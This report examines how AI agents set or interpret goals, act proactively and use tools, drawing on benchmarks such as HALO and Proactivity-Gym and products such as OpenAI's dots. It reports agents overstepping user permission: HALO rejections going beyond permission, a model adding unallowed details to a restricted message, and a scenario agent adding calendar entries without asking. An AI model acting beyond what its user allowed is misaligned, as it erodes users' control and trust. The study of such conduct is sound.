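Voyager drew on older research into "autotelic" agents, which define their own goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) outlines the history of this research. Early researchers added a reward for novelty or surprise to the environment's own reward. Later ones built agents that proposed their own goals and were rewarded for making progress on them. But an agent can generate endless goals that are neither learnable nor interesting. To help agents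 choose better ones, some researchers ask a language model what would be interesting to try next, on the theory that it has learned from its training text what people find interesting.

In all of these systems, people wrote the rule that determined which goals were better. The family's agent would be autotelic in this sense if its developer rewarded it for mastering new areas of personal finance and the agent itself chose to start with tax.

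### Experiments in which agents chose their own aims

Molinaro and colleagues tested whether language models choose goals as people do. They used an alchemy game in which the player picks one of six potions to brew and then tries to guess the right sequence of two or four ingredients. Some recipes share a hidden structure, so learning one can help with another. After a short practice, players had 144 turns on which they could attempt any potion. The researchers then gave them a surprise test on all the recipes, having offered no reward for learning them.

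The researchers compared 175 people with 50 runs each of five models. Four were general-purpose (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and the fifth, Centaur, was specially trained on psychology experiments. People explored gradually, learned to make various potions and differed a good deal from one another. Most models either found one recipe and kept using it or performed surprisingly poorly, and runs of the same model were much alike. Asking models to reason step by step, or to answer as if they were the university students in the original study, helped only a little.

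A player who brews the same potion 144 times succeeds on nearly every turn but learns almost nothing. This isn't clearly a mistake, because the game offers no reward for learning. The study provides good evidence that these models choose differently from people, but less evidence about whether they can choose well. The models also chose from a menu of six goals, so none had to generate its own. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning effort. The conclusions held when the researchers repeated the test with the newer GPT-5.4, which played the same online version as the human participants.

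In September 2025, Szeider ran six models three times each without giving them a list of tasks to choose from. Each run was a loop of ten cycles, with the agent's output from one cycle fed into the next. The agents had a persistent memory and could message a human operator, but they had no other way to affect the outside world. The prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want."

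All 18 agents found something to do, and Szeider sorted their behavior into three patterns. Seven agents set themselves projects and worked through them. Four ran experiments on their own thinking, such as predicting their next action and checking the prediction. The other seven wrote philosophy about their own nature. The pattern depended heavily on the model. All six runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, while all three runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy.

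One o3 agent began by reading about ant colonies, which have inspired algorithms for finding good routes. Ants mark promising paths with pheromones, and the agent proposed "negative" pheromones that would mark bad ones. Over the following cycles it wrote an algorithm, analyzed it mathematically, planned an experiment and drafted the code. It couldn't run the code, so it reasoned through the program instead and identified four bugs.

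The agent set only part of this goal itself. It chose the ant algorithm, which nobody had asked for, and stayed with it for most of the run, but the instruction to explore came from Szeider's prompt. The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it that it must choose what to explore. The agent's stated objective, to "build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration", repeats part of the prompt almost word for word. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect training data and the design of the models.

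A year later, a larger experiment put 13 copies of an agent on a simulated island for 30 hours each (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026, *Is this machine playing?*). The agent was Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, with commands to move, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. The island had hills, 12 cubes, a rock and a ring, but no score. A program started each session with the word "Begin" and prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped. Every hour, software cleared the agent's context and reset the island. Only the agent's files survived, so the agent had to write something down for an aim to last beyond the hour.

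The agents built towers, drew patterns with cubes, bowled with the rock and ran small physics experiments. One surrounded a monument with eight cubes and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground. Others kept returning to the hills to beat their own height records. Eight of the 13 reached the island's highest point. Another never got onto a raised platform and spent most of its time making pictures. Some agents rested, answering each prompt to continue with only a single dot.

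After the agents had spent 30 hours on the island, Cloos and colleagues gave them four measurable tasks, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time. These experienced agents generally did better than newcomers. Deleting their notes about a technique lowered performance on the task that needed it, while deleting a false belief from the notes improved performance.

The nearest thing to a self-set goal in these experiments is an agent's return, hour after hour, to beat a height record. It kept this aim over several sessions, and no person gave it that particular aim. However, the agents had a file describing them as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring and learning. To check how much depended on the file, the researchers ran five more agents without it and with a shorter system prompt. They also describe the agents' goals as "held lightly". For example, when one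 agent threw the ring into the sea, it switched to building a heart in the ring's memory. This falls short of the persistence people imagine when they worry about an agent with aims of its own.

Neither Szeider's agents nor the islanders had an assigned task. A family's budgeting agent, by contrast, has a job, instructions and usually some approval rules. The experiments show that a model with no task will often invent one and can pursue it across sessions. An agent that already has a task might never invent another. Testing this would require giving an agent ordinary work and a goal file it can edit, then counting how often it adds a lasting aim that the work doesn't call for.

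### Choosing experiments within a given question

In scientific research, deciding what to pursue is part of the work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines "research taste" as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Its benchmark measures the last two. Every participant receives a fixed problem in AI research, such as improving a model's training data, so participants choose how to pursue the goal but do not set it.

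Jaffe and Sherburn divide the work between two agents to separate judgment from programming skill. The model under test acts as the Researcher and describes an experiment in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The Researcher then designs the next experiment. The cycle repeats until the experiments have used 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, or 120 hours have passed.

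Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to attempt the same eight tasks under the same limits, with at least two experts on each task. They used the best human attempt as the baseline and asked how much computing each model needed to reach the same score. A model that reaches that score in 20 hours when the expert took 40 has a multiplier of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models tested, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration, so the sudden progress is in how efficiently models reach a good result.

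The experiments were competent but not original. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the submitted solutions by how much they departed from published work. Some followed a known recipe, others combined or modified known components, and none contained a newly invented one. A search through about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs found no inventions either. Of the human experts' submissions, 20% followed known recipes, 72% combined known components and 8% modified them, so none contained an invention. The result doesn't distinguish models from experts, and a task limited to 40 hours on one chip may not give either much reason to invent.

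In one variation, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, telling the Researcher only that a hidden score existed, so it had to work out what a good result would be. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the human experts had known the scoring method. In almost every run, the models made up their own tests. Opus 5.0 often built them from public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden dataset. Opus 4.5 mostly reused its own training data, and its tests often predicted the real score poorly.

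TasteVal doesn't test the ability to choose a problem, which Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge may be improving more slowly. This ability is also harder to grade. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model must pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers prefer. Even though Anthropic looked for cases on which people agree, it estimates that human researchers match the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time. If experts disagree this often, a model's score can't establish whether the model chooses good projects.

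*IdeaTaste* (2026) took another approach, comparing more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the papers that human scientists in the same area later published. The agents fell well short of the human communities overall. A proposal was much more likely to share a later paper's problem, and the reasons for studying it, than its method or detailed plan.

This seems to conflict with TasteVal, where the best model beat experts at designing experiments, but the two benchmarks score different things. A TasteVal model runs its experiments, learns from the results and gets credit for whatever works. An IdeaTaste agent gets credit for resembling what people later did, so a better approach that nobody published would count as a miss. IdeaTaste agents were also given a direction to work in, so their success at matching human problems is evidence that they can find a plausible question within a given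 field, not that they can choose the field.

### Is interpreting a goal the same as setting one?

If agents receive their goals from people, it matters how much of the goal people supply. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis et al., 2026), a framework for companies that use agents to manage supply chains, divides the path from a goal to an action into stages and classifies agents by the stage at which they take over the main responsibility. At level 1 the agent only carries out actions. At level 2 it also forms the tasks, at level 3 it breaks the goal into subgoals, and at levels 4 and 5 it interprets the goal. A human owns the goal at every level.

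In the household, a level 1 agent would follow the family's list of steps. At level 3, the family might ask it to cut spending by 10% and leave it to find where. At level 4 or 5, they could tell it to get their finances in order and let it work out what that means.

Trumpler and colleagues also write that goals may "emerge internally during execution", but they explain that these are subgoals that arise during planning. They took the idea of human ownership of goals from earlier schemes, including the five levels of Feng and colleagues, not from observing agents. In their experiment, a simulated beer supply chain, they measured how autonomy affected costs.

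One objection is that the family no longer owns the goal at the higher levels. "Get our finances in order" could mean paying off the mortgage early, building up emergency savings or investing for retirement, which all compete for the same money. If the agent decides on the mortgage, it has made the most important choice, and the family has supplied little more than a topic. On this view, a loosely worded standing goal is a self-set goal, even though it nominally comes from a person.

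One reply is that the family can inspect what the agent is doing and stop it, and products do allow this. Keverenge reports that dots have an Activity View, where users can watch and redirect ongoing work, and Custom Rules, which can block an action or require approval for it. A family that sees money going to the mortgage can tell the agent to save it instead.

This reply has a practical weakness and a logical one. The practical weakness is that people have to check what the agent does and recognize what it means. A list of transfers shows that money went to the mortgage, but it may not show that the agent has decided to prioritize the mortgage for the next ten years. The family could easily check that if the agent wrote its interpretation into the goal file. If they have to work it out from the transfers, some of the money may be hard to get back by the time they notice.

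The logical weakness is that being able to revoke a goal doesn't make a person its author. The family could delete a retirement plan that the agent had adopted by itself, just as a manager can cancel a project that an employee thought up. Control may well matter more for safety than who set the goal, but people can inspect and revoke a goal in either case, so their ability to do so doesn't show whether a person or the agent set it.

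A better test is whether the agent's aim is a reasonable reading of the instruction. Paying off the mortgage is a reasonable reading of "get our finances in order". Persuading the family to move to a cheaper city is a doubtful one, and starting a newsletter about thrift isn't a reading at all. A looser instruction allows more readings, and an agent that picks one of them is still interpreting the instruction. An agent sets its own goal when it adopts a lasting aim outside the reasonable readings without asking.

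The objection does hold in extreme cases, such as when Szeider told his agents, "Do what you want". That instruction rules nothing out, so there is nothing to interpret and the agent has to supply the aim. Most instructions to commercial agents fall between that and a request for November's grocery bill, and in some cases people will disagree about whether the agent interpreted the aim or supplied it.

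A harness can avoid much of the disagreement by treating the agent's interpretation as a proposal. Before moving any money, the agent would write that it takes the instruction to mean paying off the mortgage first, and the family would accept or correct this. The agent also has reason to ask because TasteVal's tentative results with hidden scores suggest that even a capable model may do much worse when it has to guess what counts as success. Answering would take the family a minute and would replace the agent's guess with a standing goal they had approved.

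## Acting on predicted needs without being asked

A family's budgeting agent with an approved goal might find a cheaper insurance policy at eleven at night, or while one of the parents is giving a presentation. Nobody has asked about insurance, so the agent has to guess whether the family wants to hear about it, and when. Acting on that guess is an unprompted action.

Researchers call this proactivity. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines it as anticipatory behavior that addresses a user's needs, opportunities or problems without an explicit request. In the products whose makers explain it, this mostly means that a language model reads recent messages and notes and judges whether any of them calls for help. People also describe proactivity as "initiative based on pattern prediction", which makes it sound as though the agent has studied its user's habits,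 but the process is usually simpler than that.

### From a receipt to a refund

OpenAI gives the example of a user who bought a TV a few weeks ago. The user's dot detects that the TV now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request "once you approve". *Beyond Reactivity* (2025), which introduced PROBE, a benchmark of 1,000 test cases, divides this kind of work into three steps. The agent searches the user's data, identifies the most important issue, and chooses an action to resolve it.

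In the TV example, a timer or an event would wake the agent and start the search. The receipt is in the inbox and the new price is on the store's website, so the model has to connect the two to identify the need. It then has to rule out facts that would make a message pointless. For example, the user may have returned the TV, or the store may match prices only for 14 days.

The agent then decides how far to go. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which people judged agents' unprompted help, distinguishes four levels.

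| Level | What the agent would do about the TV | Share of responses in HALO |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | look up the price and the policy, and stay silent | 10.5% |
| Attention | tell the user that the price has dropped | 69.2% |
| Preparation | fill in the refund request and leave it as a draft | 4.2% |
| Execution | send the request to the store | 16.1% |

The shares come from 8,000 responses by ten models in simulated situations. A product can restrict the same models further, such as by blocking the last level.

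An agent can do as much work when it stays silent as when it offers help. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ran an average of 16.7 commands before correctly deciding not to help, compared with 14.7 when it offered acceptable help. Users don't see the work behind a decision to stay silent, but it still costs money.

### Reading messages or learning habits

An agent can predict a need in two ways, and the older one better fits the phrase "pattern prediction". *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. Whenever a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to see a calendar or make an appointment.

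The estimate came from a classifier, a statistical program that sorts texts into categories. Horvitz's team trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. It could then keep learning from its user. If the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut saved that message as another relevant example. The classifier produced an estimate for every email, but it covered only one narrow need that its designers had chosen in advance.

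A language model doesn't need such examples. It has learned from its training text that people generally like refunds and dislike missing flights, so it can read an unfamiliar inbox and identify needs that nobody listed beforehand. But it lacks LookOut's record of how the particular user behaves. A classifier trained on a user's past choices might predict that the user never bothers with refunds under $50, while a language model can take this into account only if the information is in its context.

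Lu and colleagues, whose work Pei and colleagues cite, combined the approaches. They trained language models to propose tasks from records of computer activity, and trained a separate model on people's decisions to accept or reject such proposals. But this teaches a model what people in the training data accept, which may not suit the person using it.

OpenAI's documentation describes a language model working from stored text. *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) lists a user's memory, chat history and direct feedback as the inputs to Pulse's nightly research. OpenAI says a dot "starts with context from ChatGPT memory and learns how you like to work". Saving notes and reading them later would be enough for this, though "learns" could also refer to training. Nothing in these descriptions requires a model trained on one user's behavior, although OpenAI could use one without announcing it.

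OpenAI released Composer predictions in beta on October 9, 2026. The feature suggests a Codex user's next message based on the current thread. The user can accept the suggestion with the Tab key, but still has to send it. OpenAI turned the feature on by default for Pro subscribers in the beta.

### When is a guess worth acting on?

Whether LookOut should act depended on the action's consequences as well as the estimated probability that the user wanted it. A 40% chance that the user wants to see a calendar might justify a small offer of help, but not a meeting invitation to ten colleagues. Horvitz used expected utility, the average value of an action's outcomes weighted by their probabilities, to work out how high the probability must be to justify each action.

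Let *p* be the probability that the need is real. The agent can act or wait, and the need can be real or not, which gives four outcomes, each with a value *u* to the user:

- Value of acting = *p* × *u*(act, need) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, no need)
- Value of waiting = *p* × *u*(wait, need) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(wait, no need)

Two differences between these values are all that matters. The benefit *B* is what the user gains if the agent acts on a real need instead of waiting: *u*(act, need) − *u*(wait, need). The cost *C* is what the user loses if the agent acts and there was no need: *u*(wait, no need) − *u*(act, no need). Subtracting the second line from the first shows that acting is better when

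*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose the agent is considering a short note to its user. A useful note gains 10 points, and a useless one loses 2 because the user glances at it and moves on. The agent should send the note if the chance that it is useful is above 2 / 12, or about 17%. Now suppose the agent is considering an email to the user's landlord. The right email also gains 10 points, but a wrong one loses 60 because it embarrasses the user and the mistake has to be fixed. The threshold is now 60 / 70, or about 86%. An agent that is 70% sure in both cases should send the note and hold the email.

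The numbers are invented, but the conclusion depends only on their ratio. If a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, the threshold is 0.5.

Horvitz then adds a third choice, which is to ask. Suppose that asking about the email is worth 8 if the need is real, slightly less than sending it because the user has to answer, and costs 2 if it isn't. Asking beats silence when *p* is above 2 / 10, or 0.20. Sending without asking beats asking only when

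10*p* − 60(1 − *p*) > 8*p* − 2(1 − *p*),

which requires *p* to be above 58 / 60, or about 0.97. The possibility of asking has therefore pushed the threshold for sending the email alone from 0.86 up to 0.97, and between 0.20 and 0.97 the agent should ask. This goes a long way towards explaining why so many products stop for approval. When a question is cheap and a mistake is expensive, asking is the best choice over almost the whole range.

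The thresholds also depend on the situation. A note that counts as a disruption of 2 on a quiet evening might count as 10 in the middle of a presentation, which would raise its threshold from 0.17 to 0.5. Urgency lowers the threshold. If the price match expires tonight, waiting loses the refund, so *B* goes up.

LookOut partly accounted for this by timing its offers. Horvitz measured how long people read a message before turning to their calendar, found that they spent longer on longer messages up to a point, and had the program wait accordingly. When it couldn't identify a date, it displayed the whole week instead of guessing a day. Users could also set the thresholds for when the program asked and when it acted.

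A language model doesn't give an agent a reliable *p* for the formula. It can produce a number if asked, but a model that writes "90%" may be right much less often than that. A company can instead sort actions by their possible consequences. It lets the agent look things up and send its user notes without asking, because mistakes there do little harm, and requires consent for anything that affects other people or money. This is a crude version of Horvitz's rule, because it treats an email the user almost certainly wants the same as one that is a wild guess, but it doesn't require a reliable *p*.

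### From overnight research to read-only checks

ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI introduced on September 25, 2025, as a preview for Pro subscribers on mobile, carried very little risk. Each night it researched topics that seemed relevant to the user, and in the morning it presented the results as cards. Users could connect Gmail and Google Calendar to give it more context, but both connections were off by default. A card disappeared at the end of the day unless the user saved it or asked a question about it.

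Isaac Seiler, a student who tested Pulse, had discussed with ChatGPT how to arrange time off during a stay in Taiwan. The next day, a card suggested planning the breaks around the dates when train tickets go on sale. Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* describes a demonstration in which Pulse suggested, among other things, pescatarian dishes at a restaurant where the user was about to have dinner. OpenAI warned users that they might get tips for a project they had already finished, a mistake that wastes a few seconds.

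Pulse predicted what its users wanted to read but not when, since OpenAI had fixed delivery at once a day. Users could also choose the topic themselves, for example by asking for a roundup of local events every Friday, which is an ordinary scheduled task. OpenAI reported that many of the students who tested Pulse began to find it useful only once they told ChatGPT what they wanted to see. This is a good reason to offer feedback buttons, and some evidence that the unaided guesses were not very good.

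Dots, which came a year later, also choose when to get in touch. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reported, citing OpenAI's help pages, that dots can review connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations, but that this research is read-only. An agent with read-only access to an inbox can open messages but can't send, change or delete them.

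In the TV refund example, such a limit lets the dot find the receipt, compare prices and check the store's policy, because these steps only involve reading. The dot has to wait for the user before starting a refund request, because that changes something outside the dot. It is less clear how the limit applies to drafts. In OpenAI's story of the forgotten invoice, the dot prepared the document before anyone approved it, so the limit presumably applies to the user's apps and not to files on the dot's own computer.

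A read-only limit prevents a dot from sending an email by mistake, but it doesn't make mistakes harmless. If a dot misreads an airline's rules and warns its user that a ticket is about to expire, the user may cancel the trip, even though the dot itself changed nothing. The limit also applies only to work that nobody requested. A user can let a dot do more through its approval rules.

Early testers mostly praise the messages. In *Vibe Check*, Shipper (2026) describes trying a dot for several days shortly before the launch. While Shipper was rescheduling a flight, the dot warned that the new time would clash with an unread meeting request in Slack. A person could easily miss this conflict because the flight and the request were in different apps.

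In the same test, Shipper also had frequent problems with permissions and dropped messages, and the dot often failed to connect to the browser inside the app. Both had trouble determining whether the dot should work on its own computer, in that browser or in a separate conversation. Shipper found the version too buggy to recommend and advised most readers to wait a week or two, although Shipper was by then in the habit of using Boo.

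Ortiz, who had been skeptical of agents, set up a dot on a whim and began receiving notifications without giving it further instructions. Ortiz found them amazing but gave no examples. Siegler, who tested both Muse and dots, described one agent that sent a reminder to answer a message before a deadline stated in it, and another that found related emails, which would have taken minutes to locate by hand.

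Nobody in these accounts counted the useless notifications. A tester remembers the flight conflict and forgets the six trivial messages, so even sincere enthusiasm doesn't show how often a dot guesses right. Measuring that requires recording every guess, right or wrong.

### How often the guesses are right

Benchmarks measure how well agents predict needs, although few test finished products. The usual measures are precision, the share of an agent's offers that are wanted, and recall, the share of real needs for which it offers something. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) collects results for models that watch a person's activity on a desktop computer and suggest tasks. In these results, a false alarm is a suggestion that a trained model, acting as judge, rejects.

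| System | Precision | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48% | 98% | 52% |
| Qwen2-7B, trained for proactivity | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained for proactivity | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary version | 38% | 99% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary version with a separate trigger | 57% | 97% | 43% |

These models have recall near 100% because they nearly always suggest something, and about half of their suggestions are unwanted. Training helped Llama, but adding a separate trigger, called TGL, to the ordinary version helped more. TGL also raised the ordinary Qwen2-7B's precision from 44% to 56%. A model that is good at writing suggestions may therefore be bad at deciding when to make them.

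Whether 48% precision is good enough depends on the action. With the values used earlier, 100 notes at that precision would give the user 48 × 10 − 52 × 2 = 376 points of benefit, while 100 emails would give 48 × 10 − 52 × 60 = −2,640. The result for notes assumes that each useless one takes away only 2 points, but a user who gets dozens a day may turn off all notes, including the useful ones.

*ProAgentBench* (2026) reports similar results on data from real computer use, with most precision scores for predicting when a user needs help between 50% and 60%. In one false alarm, a person had several tabs open in the Edge browser, including a page about Google's Gemini. The model inferred that the person might be doing research but couldn't determine the exact activity. It concluded, "Therefore, the user may require assistance," which could be true of almost anyone at a computer.

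Some of these models are old by late 2026, but *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that more capable models automatically guess better. It tested 16 models at 624 points in 198 conversations where the user had implied a need without stating it. One of the harder skills was offering something useful after a task was complete, and a model's scores on six standard benchmarks only weakly predicted how well it did this.

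HALO covers newer models and uses human judges. Pei and colleagues created 50 fictional people, each with email, a calendar, chats, contacts, a wallet and stored files, and wrote 400 scenarios in which events gradually reveal a need. An agent sees the events up to some moment, can look up more information, and then intervenes or stays silent. Twenty annotators marked whether each of the 8,000 responses was acceptable and, if not, what was wrong with it.

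Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 72.9% of its responses acceptable, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 69.8%. GPT-OSS-20B did worst, with 30.4%. These scores include cases where the model was right to stay silent, so they aren't the same as precision. When Gemini 3.8 Flash did intervene, about 72% of its interventions were acceptable (401 of 559). That is well above the threshold of 0.17 for a note but below the 0.86 for the email. However, the figure combines notes with more serious actions, so it doesn't show how reliable either kind is on its own.

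Most of the failures came from doing too much, as 61.2% of the 3,575 responses that annotators rejected came too early, went further than the evidence or the user's permission supported, or both. Early interventions were almost three times as common as late ones. Intervening more can also make an agent worse overall. In 623 situations that both models faced, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened far more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. It gained 5.9 percentage points from additional acceptable help but lost 20.7 points by intervening when it should have stayed silent.

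The two common kinds of action failed in opposite ways. Among well-timed interventions that annotators still rejected, 53% of the reminders offered too little help, while 76% of the executed actions went too far. In one scenario, the user's stored permission allowed the agent to send a family member a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly that, and the annotator accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a location and a request about Saturday morning, which might have been helpful but which the user had not allowed.

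Agents seem to give better reminders when they look things up first. Reminders were acceptable 59% of the time when the agent had read relevant records or files, and 41% when it had not. The gap shrank to about 9 points when Pei and colleagues compared responses to the same situations, and even the smaller gap doesn't prove that reading caused the improvement.

Each moment in HALO starts afresh, so an annotator never sees a tenth interruption after nine others. This weakness matters for always-on agents. The scenarios are also artificial ones written by a language model, and the annotators had broadly similar backgrounds. People who like a lot of help might have accepted some responses that these annotators rejected.

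Oh and colleagues built a simulation, Proactivity-Gym, in which consequences do accumulate. Its ten scenarios last seven to ten simulated days each, and a simulated user reacts to what the agent does. For a given task, this user may want the agent only to prepare material, to suggest something for review, or to carry the task out. One measure is how often the agent matches that preference. Claude Opus 5 did so 52.4% of the time, the best result of the nine models, and the others ranged from 39% to 51%. Choosing at random among the three options would match about a third of the time.

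The main results are for models with reasoning switched off, which could make the models look worse than they are. When Oh and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol reason at increasing levels of effort, its score for finding and doing useful work rose from 50.0 to 58.9 out of 100, but its scores for respecting the user's preferences leveled off. More reasoning seems to help an agent more with the work itself than with judging how much of it the user wants done.

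### Is unrequested help intrusive?

The obvious objection is that people don't want unrequested help. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* raised this objection when Pulse appeared, citing Clippy, the animated paperclip that offered unwanted help to Microsoft Office users. It also noted complaints that ChatGPT's persistent memory felt intrusive, and a risk that people would share more personal details in the hope of better recommendations. This last concern applies however accurate the guesses are, because an agent has to read someone's private messages even to find out that they contain nothing it should mention.

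Oh and colleagues gave 30 students and professionals written scenarios in which an agent offered help. Participants accepted only 26.7% of offers of correct help that competed with work they were already doing, but 97.8% when the agent worked while they slept, even though the result needed correcting in the morning. The competing help also used resources the participants needed, so interruption alone doesn't explain the gap. Even when immediate help took only ten minutes to review and didn't interfere with anything else, 64.4% preferred to have the work done overnight.

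This supports Pulse's single morning delivery more than it supports an agent that sends texts throughout the day. It is less clear how this applies to a warning of a flight conflict, which may be worthless by the next morning.

The participants also objected to agents that ignored their wishes, even when no harm followed. In one scenario, a user tells an agent always to ask before adding study sessions to the calendar. The agent asks on the second day, but on the fourth it adds a session without asking, although the session fits the schedule and the details are right. Across such scenarios, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent went from respecting the user's wishes to overriding them, and rose by only 1.27 when it went back to respecting them. When an agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43.

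The participants were all familiar with language models and were rating stories about somebody else's agent. They may be more or less forgiving of an agent that has just saved them $300. Still, the result suggests that one unwanted action makes the user less willing to accept the next one, which the simple formula leaves out. The *C* of a mistake should therefore include some of the value of future help.

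OpenAI has responded to this objection. Some months before Pulse, its employee Samir Ahmed told Axios in an interview about ChatGPT's memory that being helpful rather than annoying was the company's "north star". Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, argued that many people don't know what to ask for, and that Pulse would give everyone the kind of support that only the wealthy could afford. OpenAI also limited Pulse to a finite set of cards each day, and the announcement said Pulse was meant "to work for you, not to keep you scrolling". Platformer nonetheless called it "a new feed to scroll".

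For dots, OpenAI relies more on user control. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) promises to "keep important decisions in your hands", and users can pause a dot at any time. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about unwanted actions, but a weaker one to unwanted messages, because a message has already interrupted the user by the time they decide it was a nuisance. Siegler warns that assistants could drive people away by being annoying or "creepy", but thinks Muse and dots have so far judged this well.

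Horvitz's 1999 system, LookOut, was designed to offer help politely. It could appear as an animated character that offered help aloud. If the user replied "not now" or "go away", the character nodded and disappeared. If the user ignored it, it made an apologetic gesture and left. The higher the system's estimate of the probability that the user wanted help, the longer the character waited for a reply.

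Relying on manners and off switches assumes that the agent is trying to serve its user's interests. Horvitz's *B* and *C* are the user's gains and losses, but the company sets the defaults and may have gains of its own. Meta, for example, plans to take a cut of Muse transactions, so it would gain from any suggestion that leads to a purchase. If a company added its own gain of 10 to the user's benefit of 10, the threshold for sending a note would fall from 0.17 to 2 / 22, or 0.09. The agent would then send notes with only a one-in-ten chance of being wanted. The user would see somewhat more suggestions, each harmless, and would notice the change only by counting the useless ones.

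## Access to tools and authority to act

An agent that suggests the wrong internet plan wastes a few seconds of its user's time. If it can also sign in to the provider's website and pay bills, a mistake can cost money. Companies describe such agents as having "broad access", a phrase that covers three things. Reach is the set of tools an agent can call. Selection is which of those tools it chooses at each step. Authority is what it may do with a tool without asking a person.

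Suppose a household's $75 internet bill is due on Friday. One agent is connected to the family's email, bank, internet provider and 200 other apps, but needs consent for every payment. It has wide reach and little authority, so it can find the bill and fill in the payment form, but must then wait for approval. Another agent has only a payment service and permission to pay any bill under $100. Despite its narrow reach, it could pay a fake bill while the family is asleep. Choosing the wrong tool is a risk mainly for the first agent, which might pay from the savings account because two banking tools have similar descriptions.

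Keverenge reported that dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps, but a dot can use an app only after its user connects it. If a user has connected Gmail, a calendar and Slack, the dot can use those three apps and can also act through a browser and its own computer.

### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

A connector is a link that lets an agent read from or act in an outside application. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. Constellation Research's *OpenAI sets SDKs for app integrations, agentic AI building blocks* described MCP as the "connective tissue between ChatGPT and applications" at the time of OpenAI's developer conference in October 2025.

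A shared standard saves a great deal of programming. Developers might have to build 1,000 separate connections to link ten agents to 100 apps. If all the agents and apps use MCP, developers need to add support for the protocol only 110 times, once for each agent and each app.

If the internet provider supported MCP, the agent would get the bill as follows:

1. The provider runs an MCP server, a program that offers parts of its service as tools.
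2. The user links an account, usually through OAuth, a sign-in system in which the provider asks the user to confirm what the agent may access. The provider then issues a token, a digital pass that may cover viewing bills but not paying them.
3. The harness asks the server for its list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. A payment tool might need an amount and an account number.
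4. The model reads the descriptions and requests the tool that fetches a bill.
5. The harness sends the request to the server with the token. The server checks the token and returns the bill, and the harness adds it to the prompt.

The model never contacts the provider directly, so both the harness and the server can refuse a request. If the token covers only viewing, the server will reject a payment even if the harness forwards the model's request for one. The token's permissions are therefore the first thing to check for a user who wants a limit that holds whatever the model does.

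### Browsers, computers, logins and payments

Many companies have a website but no connector. An agent can use a browser to work with these sites. The model reads a page, requests a click or some typing, and reads the result. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that runs on a remote computer and can keep working after the user's own computer is off. It has its own cookies and logins, so it doesn't start with access to the accounts open on the user's device.

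OpenAI recommends using a connector instead of the browser when a connector supports the task. A payment tool has defined inputs that software can check, while a web page can have dozens of buttons whose functions the model has to work out.

Websites can also limit what an agent does through a browser by blocking automated visitors. The tester in MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* got mixed results. Some sites' security measures prevented login, and the feature didn't work at all in Safari on a Mac. At other times the agent asked the tester to take over, but the interface had frozen.

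Each dot also has its own computer in the cloud, where it can write and run programs. It can therefore do jobs for which nobody has made a tool, such as turning two years of bills into a chart of price increases. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI’s Dots*, reports that a new dot has access only to this virtual Linux computer and asks for permission as its tasks require more access.

A user can also give a dot access to a Mac, but only one at a time, and the ChatGPT app has to be open on it. Voorhees, who runs scripts on two other Macs, found this awkward. Before the dot could update a script on one of them, Voorhees had to connect to that Mac remotely, authorize the dot from there, and then switch back. Because the user has to authorize each Mac this way, a dot can't add another of its user's computers by itself.

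Since December 2, 2026, dots have also been able to sign in to supported websites with saved logins. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the login can come from ChatGPT's password manager, a connected 1Password vault, or the password manager on the user's phone. With 1Password, the user picks the login, checks the website's address and approves. OpenAI has not published a list of the supported websites.

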